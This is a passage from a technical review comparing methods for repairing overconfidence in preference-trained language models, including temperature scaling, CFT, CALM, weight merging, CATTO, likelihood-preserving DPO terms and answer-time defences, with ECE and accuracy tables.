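Four of the five researchers on the 2026 paper by Jin and colleagues had also worked on CFT. Their method, CALM, replaces the single temperature with a separate temperature and additive shift for each token in the vocabulary. Training alternates between an inner problem, which fits the model's weights to correct answers under the current temperatures and shifts, and an outer problem, which adjusts the temperatures and shifts to raise the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out questions.

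The outer problem does not use known answers, so it is less likely to overfit to one dataset. But because it does not account for whether the model is right, it could make the model underconfident. The inner problem limits this effect. The researchers did need known answers to choose the training settings, because they selected those with the lowest ECE.

The table gives average ECE over the same four model families in both papers.

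| Repair | CFT paper, similar questions | CFT paper, ARC-Challenge | CALM paper, similar questions | CALM paper, trained on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | 0.118 | – | 0.171 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.042 | 0.170 |
| CFT | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.241 | 0.183 |
| CALM | – | – | 0.138 | 0.078 |

CFT is the best repair in the first paper but the worst in the second. Unfamiliar data can't explain this, because the gap is widest on questions similar to the training data. On those questions, CFT raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points in the second paper, compared with 1 to 4 in the first, so the second paper's models had probably fitted their training answers more closely. Once a model gets its training questions right, it can still lower its cross-entropy loss by becoming more confident about them, as Guo and colleagues argued for image classifiers. If so, CFT works only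 when training stops early enough. Parikh and colleagues also saw little benefit from the regularised version, which lowered a DPO model's ECE from 0.195 to 0.188 in one example.

CALM did best on unfamiliar data and lowered ECE for all four models, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. When exam questions were available for fitting, a single temperature gave a lower ECE than CALM on every model. Jin and colleagues warn that the results for Tülu and Mistral varied more across three seeds.

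They also tested free-text answers, training on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and used each group's share of the samples as the confidence. Average ECE was 0.085 before any repair, 0.067 after CALM and 0.111 after CFT with its best setting. The unrepaired models were much better calibrated here than on the exams, so part of their miscalibration on the exams may come from how they assign probability to option letters.

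### Merging with an earlier checkpoint

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, repaired models without further training by mixing the weights of a base model with those of its chat version. A coefficient $\lambda$ of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the chat model, and 0.5 gives an even blend.

The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B, with accuracy and ECE measured on MMLU-Pro. IFEval is the share of formatting and length instructions the model followed, and a higher ToxiGen score means less toxic text. Implied mean confidence again assumes overconfidence in every bin. This is reasonable for every row except the base model, so the base model's cell gives a range.

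| $\lambda$ | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 0.40–0.45 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | 43.9% | 0.125 | 0.56 | 26.6% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 0.71 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.395 | 0.82 | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 0.84 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (chat) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 0.93 | 77.1% | 86.4 |
| 1.5 | 29.5% | 0.608 | 0.90 | 58.8% | – |
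| 2 | 11.6% | 0.672 | 0.79 | 10.4% | – |

Going from the chat model to the even blend lowers ECE by 0.268. About 0.225 of that comes from lower confidence and 0.043 from regained accuracy. Temperature scaling could have lowered the confidence but not restored the accuracy. The regained accuracy suggests that post-training hadn't erased the knowledge, since averaging two sets of weights adds no new facts. The blend was also slightly more accurate than the base model.

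The last two rows show models whose weights were moved past the chat model's, in the same direction as post-training. Hu and colleagues write that the model becomes progressively more overconfident there. Lost accuracy causes the entire increase in the gap between confidence and accuracy, because the implied mean confidence falls. Moving the weights in this direction mostly raises confidence at first, then mostly lowers accuracy.

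Merging can reduce safety and instruction following, which a plot of accuracy against ECE doesn't show. Moving Gemma a tenth of the way back to its base model loses about two thirds of the safety gain on ToxiGen. For Llama-3.1-8B, Hu and colleagues highlight a blend at $\lambda=0.9$ that slightly improves accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks and cuts ECE from 0.198 to 0.074. The same blend follows 39% of the IFEval instructions, compared with 73% for the chat model.

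They merged across all of post-training, so their results can't isolate the effect of DPO. Merging a DPO model with the SFT checkpoint it started from would be a better test.

### CATTO, a calibration term inside DPO

Parikh and colleagues tried to prevent the damage during training. Their method, CATTO, adds a term to the DPO loss for every token. Let $c$ be the probability of the model's top token, $p^*$ the probability of the token in the training response, and $\bar p$ that of its strongest competitor. The term is

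$$\tilde z(1-c) + (1-\tilde z)c, \qquad \tilde z = \sigma(p^* - \bar p)$$

Here $\tilde z$ is a proxy for the probability that the top token is correct. For the rejected response, the method uses $1-\tilde z$ instead. Parikh and colleagues derive the term from the average absolute difference between confidence and correctness, which is never smaller than ECE. They suggest that reducing this upper bound also reduces ECE.

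Minimising the average absolute difference between a model's confidence and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) does not necessarily minimise expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a model's top token is right 70% of the time. At a confidence of 0.7, ECE is zero and the average absolute difference is 0.42. At a confidence of 1, ECE rises to 0.30, but the average absolute difference falls to 0.30. Minimising this difference therefore pushes confidence to 1 whenever the model is right more than half the time, and as low as possible when it is right less than half the time. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, because in this example it is lowest at a confidence of 0.7.

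CATTO still lowered ECE relative to DPO, by 0.022 to 0.076 on familiar datasets and by 0.015 to 0.104 on unfamiliar ones. Accuracy rose by about 3 points on average, and the largest loss was 1.3 points. The term probably helps by teaching the model to tell right answers from wrong ones. When two equally long responses share their opening words, the chosen and rejected terms cancel over those words. Once the responses differ, training raises confidence in chosen tokens that the model already predicts and lowers confidence in rejected ones. In these data, the chosen answers were correct and the rejected ones were wrong.

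CATTO left most of the calibration error on the familiar datasets, where ECE had averaged 0.25 after DPO. Its ECE there was only 0.002 to 0.012 lower than that of the better of two other repairs, RCFT and DPO with a cross-entropy calibration term. Most test sets had 500 questions, so differences that small are weak evidence that CATTO's particular formula matters.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* presents an earlier calibrated version of DPO that targets the confidence a model states in words. The method's success is therefore little evidence of whether the token probabilities can be repaired.

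### Terms that keep the chosen response likely

Other methods target likelihood displacement. DPO-Positive, introduced in *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis et al., 2024), subtracts a penalty from the preference margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan et al., 2024) adds the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss.

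The two terms should affect calibration differently. Consider a group of questions that a model can't tell apart, with two possible one-token answers. The first answer is correct for 70% of the questions, every pair prefers the correct answer, the reference model gives both answers equal probability, and beta is 0.1. The exact optima are:

| Loss | Probability of the first answer |
|---|---|
| DPO | 99.98% |
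| DPO plus the SFT loss, equally weighted | 72% |
| DPO-Positive, penalty weight above 2.7 | 50% |

The SFT loss almost removes the exaggeration, because its pull towards 70% is much stronger than DPO's pull towards certainty at such a low beta. DPO-Positive leaves the model where it started, which preserves good calibration if the model had it but doesn't teach the model the true frequency.

These calculations assume an idealised case, and the evidence from real models concerns accuracy and collapse, not ECE. ORPO, which contains an SFT term, was the most accurate of the 20 losses Li compared. In *ECHO*, a likelihood term didn't prevent collapse. Neither term can improve factual accuracy much if the chosen responses are false.

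### Defences at answer time

Huang and colleagues also tried to catch confident errors without retraining. They tested five defences:

- a prompt that tells the model to admit uncertainty
- a second turn in which the model reviews its answer
- sampling several answers and declining to answer if they disagree
- DoLa, which subtracts an intermediate layer's logits from the final ones
- declining to answer when the entropy is above a threshold

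They required a defence to keep at least 97% of the answers that were confident and right, and they report that none of the five defences removed more than 8.3% of confident errors. In their main table, only three of the five meet the requirement, as the prompt kept 65.2% of right answers and self-review kept 81.4%.

A more detailed table of four models shows that some of these figures are mismatched. The 65.2% matches Qwen3-8B, but the prompt removed 74.8% of that model's confident errors, not the 5.6% in the main table. The best result that meets the requirement is again 8.3% in the detailed table, this time for the entropy threshold on Mistral-7B-Instruct. But the defences may not account for all of the reductions, because plain decoding with no defence also removed 3.7% of Mistral's confident errors.

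The defences look so ineffective largely because they must keep 97% of right answers. Discarding answers at random under that requirement would remove about 3% of the errors. A looser entropy threshold removed 42% of Mistral's confident errors, along with 16.5% of its confident right answers. Right and wrong answers therefore differ in entropy, but they overlap too much for a filter to remove many errors while keeping nearly every right answer.

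Voting fails for a different reason: when the researchers sampled Mistral's answers ten times at a temperature of 0.7, 68% of the confident errors recurred as the same wrong answer. Among its confident answers, agreement between samples distinguished right from wrong barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.535.

### Cost, data and unfamiliar questions

| Repair | Extra work | Data needed | On unfamiliar questions |
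|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Fitting one number | Labelled questions | Helped in one paper, raised ECE for two of four models in another |
| CFT | A short fine-tuning run | Labelled questions (3,000 in the original tests) | Helped in one paper, raised ECE for two of four models in another |
| CALM | Fine-tuning with extra inner steps | Labelled examples and held-out questions | Lowered ECE for all four models, with an 8-point accuracy loss for one |
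| Merging | No training | Base and chat weights, and a test to choose $\lambda$ | No fitting to a dataset, but weaker safety and instruction following |
| CATTO | An added term during DPO | Pairs of right and wrong answers | Lower ECE than DPO |
| SFT term or DPO-Positive | An added term during DPO | The existing pairs | No ECE reported |
| Answer-time defences | Up to ten samples per question | Labels only for tuning thresholds | Removed at most 8.3% of confident errors |

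RCFT is much more expensive than plain CFT. Parikh and colleagues put its cost at 18 to 39 times that of DPO.

### Wrong scale or lost information

Overconfidence in option letters seems to be mainly a problem of how confidence is scaled. A single well-fitted temperature removes most of the calibration error, and lower confidence accounts for about five sixths of the improvement in the even Gemma blend. Post-training also raised Gemma's mean confidence on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from about 40% to over 90% with little change in accuracy.

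Confident errors on factual questions are harder to repair by rescaling. In Mistral's confident errors, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 6 on TriviaQA and 42 on PopQA, and changing the temperature can't move it to the top. Preference training probably didn't cause most of these low rankings, because the correct token ranked first in only 4.1% of the base model's confident errors and 3.8% of the chat model's. The knowledge was often missing to begin with. When Huang and colleagues put the correct fact in the prompt, Mistral corrected 866 confident errors but still got 407 wrong.

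In the tests by Huang and colleagues described earlier, DPO made confidence a worse guide to which confident answers were right, but the hidden states after ten epochs of DPO still held about as much information about correctness as the base model's. Adjusting the temperature can't bring that information into the output probabilities, because it only rescales the logits the model already produces. Using the information would require a separate classifier or further training on labelled answers.

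The Gemma blends show that lost accuracy is also partly reversible. Huang and colleagues' margin cap for DPO preserved accuracy over ten epochs but did not lower the implied mean confidence, so repairing the accuracy part of ECE doesn't necessarily repair the confidence part.

### Repairs for SimPO

None of these ECE tests involved repairing a SimPO model. Xiao and colleagues and Jin and colleagues used Vicuna and models trained with DPO. CATTO modifies DPO, and Huang and colleagues used SimPO only as a comparison. The evidence for the two SimPO changes discussed earlier, a finite margin target and a penalty on the pair's combined probability, concerns instruction following and benchmark accuracy.

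Temperature scaling would almost certainly lower the ECE of Huang and colleagues' SimPO model, whose confidence was far above its accuracy, but it wouldn't recover the 2.4 points of accuracy the model had lost. Merging the model with its starting checkpoint might recover them, and would also show whether the lost answers are still in the weights. This would be easy to test because merging needs no training and the starting checkpoint is public.
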